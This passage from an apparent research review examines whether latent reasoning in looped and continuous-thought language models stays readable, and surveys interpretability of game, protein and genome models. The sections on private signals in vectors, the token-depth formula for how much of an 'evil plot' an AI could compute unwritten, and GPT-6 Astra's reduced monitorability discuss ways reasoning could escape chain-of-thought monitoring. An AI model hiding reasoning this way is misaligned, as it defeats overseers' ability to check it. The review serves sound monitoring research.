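α sets how far the vector moves, and the temperature τ sets how concentrated the blend is. With α = 1 and a very low temperature, the blend contains a single token, so the method becomes ordinary token feedback. The adjustment raised scores by 0.4 to 1.2 points on three sets of mathematics problems. Moving partway towards the vocabulary therefore didn't remove anything the models needed, although the vectors may have mattered too little for this to be a demanding test.

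Deng and colleagues (2025) go further and treat latent reasoning as a superposition in vocabulary space. As with the J-lens's word directions, requiring a vector to be a weighted sum of token embeddings would probably rule out nothing if any weights were allowed. The restriction comes from using probabilities as weights, which can't be negative and must add up to one, and from allowing only a few tokens to have large weights.

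A strict blend would be easier to monitor than a free vector, because the list of tokens and weights would describe it completely. But the list might not reveal how the model uses the blend. A model could learn to use the difference between weights of 0.80 and 0.81 as a private signal, just as it could give the word "marinade" a private meaning. Even if every vector were a blend of tokens, whether the model used those tokens with their human meanings would still depend on training.

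### Several paths at once

Latent reasoning might also let a model follow many lines of thought at once, whereas a written step commits it to one. Hao and colleagues argued that a vector can hold several possible next steps and let the model rule out the bad ones later, as in a breadth-first search, which explores all the nearest options before going deeper.

Their main example is a ProsQA question about someone called Alex, who belongs to four made-up categories. They let the model reason with one vector, then made it write the next step in words to measure the probability it gave each category. "Lempus" was the most likely, at 0.33. After two vectors, the most likely category was "rorpus", at 0.87, which follows from "grimpus" and not from "lempus". The model seemed to have kept "grimpus" as an option even though it had given it a lower probability than "lempus".

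Coconut doesn't need its vectors on ProsQA, however, so it can't be getting its answers by searching in them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the category the early vectors favour is the model's final answer, which suggests that the model had settled the question before any search. In Aswal and colleagues' experiments, the placeholder model's probabilities were also spread out at first and then concentrated, although it feeds back no vectors. Mixing the training stages reversed the pattern. On arithmetic, the vectors rarely contained two intermediate results at once. Any language model also spreads its probabilities over several tokens when it is unsure, so the spread alone is poor evidence of a search.

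Parallel search does seem possible in some networks trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked out how a vector could represent every category reachable in a given number of steps by averaging the categories' embeddings, and found signs of this in a two-layer network trained from scratch on the task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding for networks trained from scratch but not for pretrained models that learned to use vectors later. A two-layer network can do little in one pass, which may be why it learns to rely on the vectors. Nobody has shown whether larger networks trained from scratch would also rely on them.

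Even a real search of this kind would use concepts that people can name. A vector that holds "lempus" and "grimpus" together would be a more compact way of storing two options that a person could write down one after the other.

### Where the readability comes from

These experiments remove token feedback from the intermediate steps, but all the models first learned from human text and then learned latent reasoning from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the readability they found may be an artifact of this training. They expect that reading vectors through the vocabulary may fail on models with a weaker natural language prior, such as models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

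The placeholder model supports this explanation. Its latent positions contain readable numbers even though it neither writes out its steps nor feeds its vectors back in, so the numbers probably come from what the model learned rather than from how it passes information between steps. Small models can work through six steps without writing them out and still compute intermediate results that a person would recognise. This is moderate evidence that human text, rather than token feedback, anchors a model's concepts to human language.

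It is much weaker evidence about the effects of long training that rewards only correct answers, where the argument for human text would predict drift. Hao and colleagues came slightly closer to testing this when they tried to train GPT-2 without the stages, but the model did no better than one that answers directly, so there was no successful vector reasoning to inspect. A proper test would start with a model that already reasons well in vectors, reward it only for its answers over a long period, and repeat the search for intermediate results as training went on. It would also need problems that the model can't solve without its vectors, because otherwise the vectors could become unreadable just because the model had stopped using them.

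## Models that repeat their layers before writing a token

Coconut and CODI learned to reason in vectors from written solutions, so the readable numbers in their vectors may only reflect that training. Models with recurrent depth are a better test because they learn to repeat their layers during ordinary pretraining, which doesn't match any particular repetition to a written step. They still learn to predict human text, so they can't show what happens without that training.

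### How the loop works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe one of the most studied examples, a model with 3.5 billion parameters called Huginn. It has only eight layers. Two entry layers, P, turn the text x into vectors e. A block of four layers, R, then runs r times, and two exit layers, C, turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

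e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_i−1), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

The starting state, s_0, is random noise, and the block receives e again on every loop.

An old method for finding square roots works in a similar way. To find the square root of 10, one starts with any positive guess, divides 10 by it, and averages the guess and the result. The average becomes the next guess. Starting from 1, this gives 5.5, then 3.66, 3.20 and 3.16, which is correct to two decimal places. Every step uses the number 10, and any positive starting guess leads to the same answer.

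The intermediate value 3.66 is a poor approximation of the answer, whereas a line in a written solution usually states a different fact. A looped model might use its loops to refine a single answer, or it might produce a new intermediate result in each loop, like the lines of a written solution.

Huginn's effective depth, the number of layers that a token's vector passes through, is 2 + 4r + 2:

| Loops (r) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
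|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective depth | 8 | 20 | 36 | 68 | 132 | 260 |

During training, Geiping and colleagues chose the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, and scored Huginn's next-token predictions as usual. The 800 billion training tokens included a lot of code and mathematics, and presumably many worked solutions. But nothing in the training matched a particular loop to a particular step in a solution.

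Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance, has a different design. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that the larger version runs all 48 of its layers four times, for a depth of 192 layers. Ouro receives the text only at the start of the first loop, and its training scores the predictions at the end of every loop.

### Looking for steps in short sums

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning in Huginn. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and ran 16 loops. They read the states with the logit lens and with a variant called the coda lens, which passes a state through the exit layers before applying the unembedding.

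The words and numbers read from a state depended heavily on the layer and the lens. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens listed words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens listed 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 for the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens mostly listed numbers, and the coda lens listed words such as "answers" and "clarification". Someone using only one lens could easily have mistaken an ordinary state for an alien one.

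Lu and colleagues then took 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were all single digits, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the loops worked like written steps, the intermediate result, 6, should rise up the list before the final result, 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final result ahead. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, which might mean the model re-evaluates its answer.

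This looks more like refinement than a sequence of steps, but the test was weak. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of problems correctly, and it may not need separate steps for a calculation as short as 2 × 3 + 1.

A course project on BlueDot's blog also decoded Huginn's states on arithmetic and logic problems, and found answers that shifted from wrong to right over the loops. *Latent reasoning interpretability*, which seems to describe the same project, notes that Huginn, unlike CODI, didn't learn its latent reasoning from an explicit chain of thought. Reading vectors through the vocabulary partly works on models like this, although Dilgren and Wiegreffe had suspected it would fail. Lu and colleagues' results do show that it is less reliable.

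Researchers can also read the states without translating them into words. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a small classifier on Huginn's states to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the classifier would score the correct one higher almost every time on school mathematics and about 80% of the time on Python problems. The states carry information about the quality of an answer that translating them into tokens might not show. Du and colleagues found similar signals in ordinary language models, so the signals aren't specific to models that repeat their layers.

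A looped model can also use a familiar method when no human language is involved. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) examines a small looped transformer that learned modular arithmetic. The transformer represents the sum of three numbers with sines and cosines, much like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. However, its training guided the intermediate states, so the result doesn't show what a looped model would learn without that guidance.

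### From boots to Italy

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the J-lens to Huginn, to the larger Ouro model, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model. They treated every repetition of a layer as a separate layer in one long model.

One prompt for Ouro was "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of the first loop, the lens showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second loop it showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, and "Italy" remained in the later loops. On an easier question, "Paris" was already the top answer at the end of the first loop. When Ouro added 47 and 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the answer didn't stabilize in the middle layers until the fourth.

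These examples look more like steps than Huginn's sums do, because "Italy" is needed to find the answer but isn't the answer. In another version of the riddle, Wang and Reid asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered "lira". The word direction for "euro" became less common in its states between the second and fourth loops, while the one for "Italy" became more common. Huginn wrongly answered "euro", and "Italy" barely appeared in its states.

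Wang and Reid also tested whether the answers depend on these concepts, by replacing one intermediate concept with another. Qwen then gave the answer that fits the new concept in 42% of trials. Ouro did so in 38% of trials when they replaced the concept in loops 2 through 4, but in only 21% when they replaced it in loop 2 alone. When replacing it in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer became more likely at first, but later loops restored the old one.

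Removing a single concept's direction in loop 2 had no effect on Ouro's correct answers. When Wang and Reid removed the ten word directions that best described each state, only 6 of 42 correct answers stayed correct. Removing ten random word directions left nearly all of them correct. Ouro's loops evidently depend on word-like content, as Claude's middle layers do, but the model can rebuild a small missing part.

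Most tokens don't need this much computation. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, an October 2026 study of eight looped models, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues recorded when each model's top choice for a token stopped changing. In six of the models, the top choice settled in the first loop for 76–89% of the tokens in their answers. Huginn was slower, settling only 33% of tokens after one loop and taking 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

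Olszowiec and colleagues also found that the models' choices changed barely more often on difficult mathematics problems than on easy ones. This seems to conflict with Wang and Reid's examples, in which harder questions took more loops. But Wang and Reid tracked specific concepts in a few prompts, whereas Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over every token in an answer. Much of any answer is easy to predict, so a few tokens that need all the loops could have little effect on the average.

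Another of their results suggests that training for reasoning can make extra loops less helpful for predicting human text. The ordinary Ouro models predicted the words of a prompt best after three or four loops. The versions with further training on reasoning did best after one or two on most datasets, and their predictions got worse with more loops. This is probably because the extra training mainly rewarded good answers rather than predicting prompts. But worse predictions of human text don't by themselves show that the models' concepts have become less human.

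### Whether the reading tools work across loops

Vocabulary projection can work better at the end of a loop than in the middle of an ordinary model. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that every loop ends at the point where the model normally produces its output, so projection doesn't apply the output layers to states they weren't trained to handle. The table gives Wang and Reid's results, where the logit lens counts as successful if its top token is the one the model goes on to write.

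| Measure | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn, 16 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers run for each token | 64 | 192 | 68 |
| Logit lens succeeds in the middle | at most 9% | 1–7% | 15–25% |
| Logit lens succeeds at the ends of loops | no loops | 64–71% | 15–25% |
| Swapping an intermediate concept gives the matching answer | 42% | 38% | 13% |

The last figure for Huginn is hard to interpret because, even without a swap, it answered only 44% of these questions correctly.

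Wang and Reid also found that the logit lens worked best after the last layer of Huginn's block, where Lu and colleagues decoded "friendships". The two studies used different prompts and measures, but it isn't clear that these differences explain the disagreement.

The J-lens works less well across loops. When Wang and Reid built it to predict Ouro's final state, it listed only punctuation for the first three loops. Distance alone doesn't explain this, because a similar lens could trace "Italy" across 39 layers in Qwen. In Ouro, the J-lens couldn't trace "Italy" from the second loop to the third, although both loops contained the concept. Wang and Reid think that each loop turns its results into a form close to output tokens, and that the next loop encodes them again in a way that one average linear map can't capture. Using a separate lens for each loop solved the problem.

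In Huginn, a lens can read only about two loops back, but a lens built for one loop works almost perfectly on another. When the model was asked for the capital of "the country famous for sushi", the researchers used a lens to find "Tokyo" in the second or third loop and in every later one. Huginn doesn't simply store such answers. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying the text after the eighth loop, the answer's typical rank fell from 11th to 2,749th within one loop, and soon to chance level.

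There is less evidence about dictionary learning. Wang and Reid broke states down into a few word directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the J-space. This method can't reveal a feature that no token expresses, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder might. The J-lens results suggest that one dictionary could work for all of Huginn's loops while Ouro might need one for each, but this is a guess.

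Wang and Reid also warn that the J-lens can miss any concept that isn't currently influencing the output. A model could therefore represent an ordinary, nameable idea without the lens detecting it.

These models are a weaker test of the anchors than they first seem, because their training directly rewards keeping states close to output tokens at many depths, which an ordinary model's training doesn't do. Ouro's training applies the unembedding at the end of every loop, and Huginn's applies the exit layers and unembedding after a random number of loops. The results show that readable intermediate concepts can arise without token feedback between them and without copying written steps, but not that the concepts would stay readable if training scored only the output of one long, fixed loop.

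### What has to pass through a token

Loops matter for monitoring because they increase how much a model can do before it has to write something down. Suppose a task needs N layers' worth of work that the model must do in order, and one pass provides a depth of D. The model then needs at least N/D passes, rounded up, and has to write a token between each pass and the next. The minimum number of intermediate tokens is

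⌈N/D⌉ − 1.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an evil plot that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with a depth of 100 needs ten passes and writes at least nine tokens between them. At a depth of 200, it needs five passes and four tokens, and at a depth of 1,000 it can finish the plot before writing anything.

The formula gives only a lower limit, and nine tokens could not describe much of a plot. Real models write far more tokens, partly because each one holds so little information. The argument also applies only to work that must be done in sequence, since a model can consider many things in parallel within one layer.

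By this measure, looping is no worse than adding layers. In Alexander's example, a four-layer model runs its two middle layers three times, so the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. This gives the model a depth of eight, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model.

A developer could in principle keep adding loops until the model never needed to write. Alexander gives several reasons why this hasn't happened. Repeated layers add computation but no new knowledge, so they probably help less than new layers would. Each loop also costs money that could pay for more written reasoning. The reason most relevant to human concepts is that models learn to reason in writing partly by reading how people do it. Human text contains no long chains of vectors to imitate, and Alexander thinks developers can't yet train models to reason at length without writing.

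*On recent results in LLM latent reasoning* adds that a loop must fit all its intermediate results into a fixed-size state. A written chain of thought passes little information at a time, but it can grow as long as the problem requires.

Huginn shows that depth alone can fall far short of written reasoning. When Lu and colleagues told it to answer school mathematics problems immediately, it got 3.1% right with 4 loops and 4.9% with 32, and going beyond 32 didn't help. With 64 loops and a written chain of thought, it got 25% or 38% right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. A stronger model might make better use of its loops, but Huginn still relied heavily on writing at a depth of 260 layers.

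### GPT-6 Astra

The depth argument became a public dispute on 1 September 2026, when The Information, a technology news site, cited an unnamed source in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI began to release the model two days later. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes The Information's claim that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning".

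As Hashim reports, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, said that if the news was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, responded with a string of expletives. Part of the alarm was about precedent. Some researchers think no company should take even a small step that weakens monitoring to improve performance, because its competitors may then do the same.

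Greenblatt's main worry is that OpenAI will scale the technique up in later models until nearly all of their reasoning is hidden, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, gave a similar warning. The summary adds that Astra seems to make only limited use of the technique, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly discussed it too.

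Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny that Astra uses loops, but he replied that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra would need to write at least roughly half as many tokens as GPT-4 needs for a long serial task, so it would still have to pass much of its hardest reasoning through text. Alexander guesses, purely as an illustration, that GPT-4 has 120 layers. Astra could then have up to 240, not far above Ouro's 192.

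This is a good answer to the claim that Astra has stopped reasoning in writing, provided the figure is accurate. It is a weaker answer to Greenblatt's worry, because OpenAI need not keep the limit in its next model. A depth limit also gives little assurance about short tasks, because a stronger model may do more useful work in each layer. A harmful decision that once took several written steps might then fit into one pass at the same depth.

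Astra's reasoning appears to be harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning, though the loops may not be the cause. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, examines the rumour that Astra hides its chain of thought. The introduction to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, summarises his conclusions. According to this summary, OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, the safety overview published with the model, that people are less able to monitor Astra's reasoning, but no evidence links this decline to loops. Raschka thinks the written reasoning is shorter because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. He compares two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol. Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

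Raschka's explanation is plausible, but shorter reasoning isn't necessarily less monitorable. A short chain can include every decision that matters, including important ones that a longer chain might omit. To find out what the loops contribute, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a similar model without them, ideally one that performs equally well.

### A missing record is not a foreign concept

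The dispute about Astra is over how much of its reasoning it writes down. We can't tell from fewer written steps whether the unwritten reasoning uses human concepts. Ouro worked out "Italy" without writing it, so its chain of thought would have contained no record of an ordinary idea. In contrast, o3 wrote "marinade" in its reasoning, but readers couldn't tell what the word meant.

A change in concepts would have to show up in the model's internal states. Researchers could train looped and ordinary models on the same text and compare their features, including features with no matching token. They could also follow one looped model through further training. Wang and Reid did something similar when they repeated their tests on a version of Ouro that had trained on about 8.3 million reasoning examples, and the main patterns hardly changed. But that training used worked examples, which would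 tend to keep the concepts familiar.

Training by reward is a harder test, and it may matter more if developers lengthen the loops, because a model can't learn from human text what a long chain of vectors should look like. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a suitable model, Ouro-RLTT, whose developers used reinforcement learning to reward the sequence of states across its four loops. Running the boot riddle and similar tests on Ouro before and after this training would show whether concepts such as "Italy" survive it.

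## Models of board games, proteins and genomes

Huginn and Ouro can reason without writing out the steps, but they learned to predict human text. Models of board games, proteins and genomes did not. Some of them still predict one token at a time, as language models do, so they come close to showing what happens when only the human text is removed. Their concepts should be less like ours if human text is the anchor, but many should still be familiar if Wentworth is right.

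### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8 × 8 board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The token vectors were random at first, so the model started with no information that C4 is next to B4. The larger of two training sets had 20 million games of random legal moves, which contain no human strategy.

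The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games doesn't explain this accuracy, since a version trained without any game that opened at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong. The model evidently had information about the board but seemed to store it in a complicated form.

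In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to classify each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were correct on up to 99.6% of squares. In the same tests, linear probes for black and white reached only 75%.

A little algebra shows why the first question was so much harder. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe that has only m and t to work with computes

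score = a × m + b × t + c,

and has to give a positive score for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases score a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases score a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c works. About half the squares in an average position are empty, so a probe that recognised those and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%, which is what the linear probes for black and white got.

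"Mine" and "theirs" suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. They are simple human concepts, but researchers first looked for others. Without "mine" and "theirs", researchers could have mistaken Othello-GPT's representation of the board for a tangled one.

To check that the model uses these directions, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added the vector for "mine" or "theirs" at one square and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, down from 2.72 without the edit. They also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour.

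Other studies have found similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can identify the player's own discs even in a one-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the game and found that they learned very similar board features.

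But the board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes finds the legal moves before the layer where the whole board can first be read, and this becomes more common towards the end. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that it may use shortcuts, such as a feature for an empty square surrounded by the player's own discs. Such a feature would be easy to describe, but a probe for the board wouldn't reveal it.

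### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Othello-GPT learned only which moves are legal. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned to win at chess by playing against itself, and with its search program it plays far better than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* because networks in earlier studies might have learned human concepts only because they were trained on human data, while AlphaZero had never seen a human game. People did give it some help, since they invented chess and designed its input, which marks each type of piece separately and always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

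The researchers took concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a fork. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe to the network's activations at every layer and at many points in training, using positions from human games. A penalty on the probe's weights made it rely on only a few of the 16,384 activations in a layer. As controls, they fitted similar probes to the network's raw input, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

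Probes could recover many concepts well. After 64,000 training steps, a probe at the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks ahead at least that far without its search program. Many concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 of the million training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. The network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material at first, and only later on subtler factors such as king safety and mobility.

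The probes didn't recover some concepts, a disproportionate number of which involved pawns. This may be a weakness of the probes, since a board usually has many pawns and a probe limited to a few activations can't easily capture them all.

When a probe fails, its errors can be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. The prediction was too favourable to White in 12 of them, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search continues through exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to anticipate the capture, but AlphaZero's network may have to. The mismatch came from a familiar idea, capturing the queen, that the two programs handle at different stages.

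The probes show only that a concept can be read from the activations. AlphaZero might instead use something that usually occurs alongside the concept. McGrath and colleagues therefore also decomposed the activations without specifying any concepts in advance. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, reports that several of the resulting factors made sense to people.

### When a concept fades in later layers

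Once AlphaZero was well trained, several of these concepts, including threats and the difference in material, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues later reported a similar pattern in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, but interpreted it more dramatically. They took an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search and probed its layers for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. Probe accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers but typically only 50–65% by layer 15, and they conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations.

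The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The last layers of a chess network have to choose a move, and they may no longer need to represent why the centre matters. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something like this in Leela Chess Zero, another very strong network. In its later layers, the important information is concentrated on the square a piece is leaving and the square it is moving to. A concept can disappear from a layer without an alien one replacing it. To show that an alien concept had replaced it, researchers would have to find what the late layers represent and then fail to describe it in human terms.

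### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked directly for concepts that people don't have. They began with the search program, which considers many possible continuations of a game. For a given position, they compared the activations along the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with those along inferior ones. They then looked for the sparsest vector v that satisfied

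v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from an inferior one. (A vector of zeros satisfies this trivially, so a working version also needs a minimum gap.) Suppose the activations have only two numbers, and are (2, 5) on the preferred line and (4, 1) on the other. The vector (0, 1) gives 5 and 1, so it qualifies, while (1, 0) gives 2 and 4 and doesn't. The second number is then a candidate for what AlphaZero was trying to increase.

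To decide where to look, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions each set's activations occupied. AlphaZero's games occupied more directions in layers 19 and 23 but fewer in the raw input, so the extra directions don't seem to come from a greater variety of positions.

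A candidate then had to pass two tests. It had to be teachable, meaning another AI agent that didn't know the concept improved faster at the relevant positions after seeing examples of it. It also had to be novel, meaning it contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games. The researchers collected chess puzzles whose solutions used the concepts that passed, and gave the puzzles to four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

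In one position, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black a chance to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers' closest description of the concept is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

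The grandmasters solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in other positions, and then took a second test. Their choices matched AlphaZero's more often the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues think the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break the usual principles of chess.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn some concepts from a self-taught system, but four players are too few to show how reliably they can do so. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help distinguish the two.

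The study complicates the grades of alienness. A concept that an expert can learn from examples but can't put into words might count as alien if the test is whether people can describe it, and as ordinary if the test is whether they can use it. The way concepts were selected also limits what the study can show about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge. The method searches only for sparse, linear concepts, and the teachability test discards any that another network can't quickly learn. The concepts shown to the grandmasters were therefore among the most learnable, and an alien abstraction would probably have been removed before anyone saw it.

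### Testing chess features against rules

Dictionary learning starts from the network's activations instead of a list of concepts, so it should be less biased towards what people already know. Lin and colleagues applied it to the attention and feed-forward layers of Leela Chess Zero. They looked at the squares where a feature responded most strongly, guessed what the feature represented, and wrote a rule a computer could check. The rule's precision is the share of the feature's responses that fit the rule, and its recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature responds.

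| What the feature seems to represent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The first two descriptions are close to complete. The last is wrong for a third of the feature's responses, and the feature doesn't respond to 90% of such threats. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a concept among several features, so that each covers only some cases. If so, something must distinguish the threats this feature responds to from the others, and the rule omits it. It could be a simple condition that nobody has thought of, a long list of conditions, or an arbitrary division made by the dictionary.

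Three chess players also rated how consistent the features were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the feed-forward layers averaged 4.15 and those from attention 3.73, compared with 2.05 for individual neurons. In one position, the network gave a checkmate in one move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced this mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence. These results are good evidence of human concepts in a self-taught system, although the table of rules covers selected interpretable features rather than a random sample.

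### Features in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. Evolution produced these sequences, so protein models are a better test than chess models of what happens when the data don't come from a human invention.

*InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2-8M, a small protein model with six layers. Each layer has 320 neurons, which the autoencoder expanded into 10,420 features. Far more features than neurons matched known biological concepts. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), *InterPLM* identified thousands of interpretable features, which matched concepts such as binding sites (where other molecules attach) and recurring structural patterns.

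The six dictionaries together contain 62,520 features, so "thousands" of matches probably leaves most of them unmatched, though this is a rough inference. *InterPLM* used a language model to describe features, then used the descriptions to suggest annotations that might be missing from protein databases.

Suppose a feature responds to one stretch in each of 100 proteins, and a database lists 80 of those stretches as binding zinc. The other 20 might also bind zinc, which would mean the database is incomplete. They might be false alarms. Or the feature might track a particular shape that usually binds zinc but sometimes doesn't, so "binds zinc" is not quite the right description. A laboratory could test whether the 20 stretches bind zinc, but a negative result wouldn't distinguish the last two possibilities.

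A feature that matches nothing at all is harder to judge. *InterPLM* shows that changing a feature's value can alter the model's predictions for other amino acids in the chain, which is evidence that the model uses the feature but doesn't show what the feature means. To rule out an artefact, researchers would also want to find the feature in separately trained dictionaries and check that a comparable feature doesn't appear in a network with random weights, since Heap and colleagues found describable features in random language models too. A feature that passed these checks and still had no description might equally represent an alien abstraction or an ordinary fact about proteins that biologists haven't discovered yet.

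Newer resources make such checks more practical. The 2026 enzyme study uses a dictionary for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The dictionary has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active for each amino acid. Its activations are publicly available for 6.8 billion proteins, so a biologist who finds a puzzling feature can look up where else it occurs. Researchers can also test features without naming them first, by using them to predict what an enzyme does, though the enzyme functions are categories that people have defined.

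### Features in genome models

Genome models read DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) found features for transcription factor binding motifs, short patterns in DNA where proteins attach to switch genes on or off. They mention that other researchers had already found interpretable features in Evo 2, a larger genome model.

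These motifs are some of the better evidence for Wentworth's view. Proteins in the cell recognised them long before biologists named them, so the motifs matter to the process that produced the data. Representing them could therefore help a model predict DNA even if no human had ever described them.

*Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for genome models, tries to connect features to measurements as well as to names. It fits a regression between the features and outside data, such as sequence length, the presence of a motif or an experimental result. A feature that predicts an experimental result could be important even if it matches no entry in a database. However, *Genome-Factory* presents this as a first step, not a validated discovery tool, and people still choose what to measure.

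### Matching finds what people have already named

Schut and colleagues use H for what humans know and M for what a machine knows. Most interpretability research studies the overlap between the two. If researchers probe a network for 100 human concepts and find all of them, they learn that H is well represented in M, but not how much of M lies outside H. A dictionary with 10,000 features could match all 100 concepts and still have 9,900 features that match no concept anyone has named.

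This selection problem can arise before anyone tries to label a feature. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero on positions from human games, and Lin and colleagues trained their dictionaries on such positions too. A feature that activates only in positions people never reach would be hard to find in this data.

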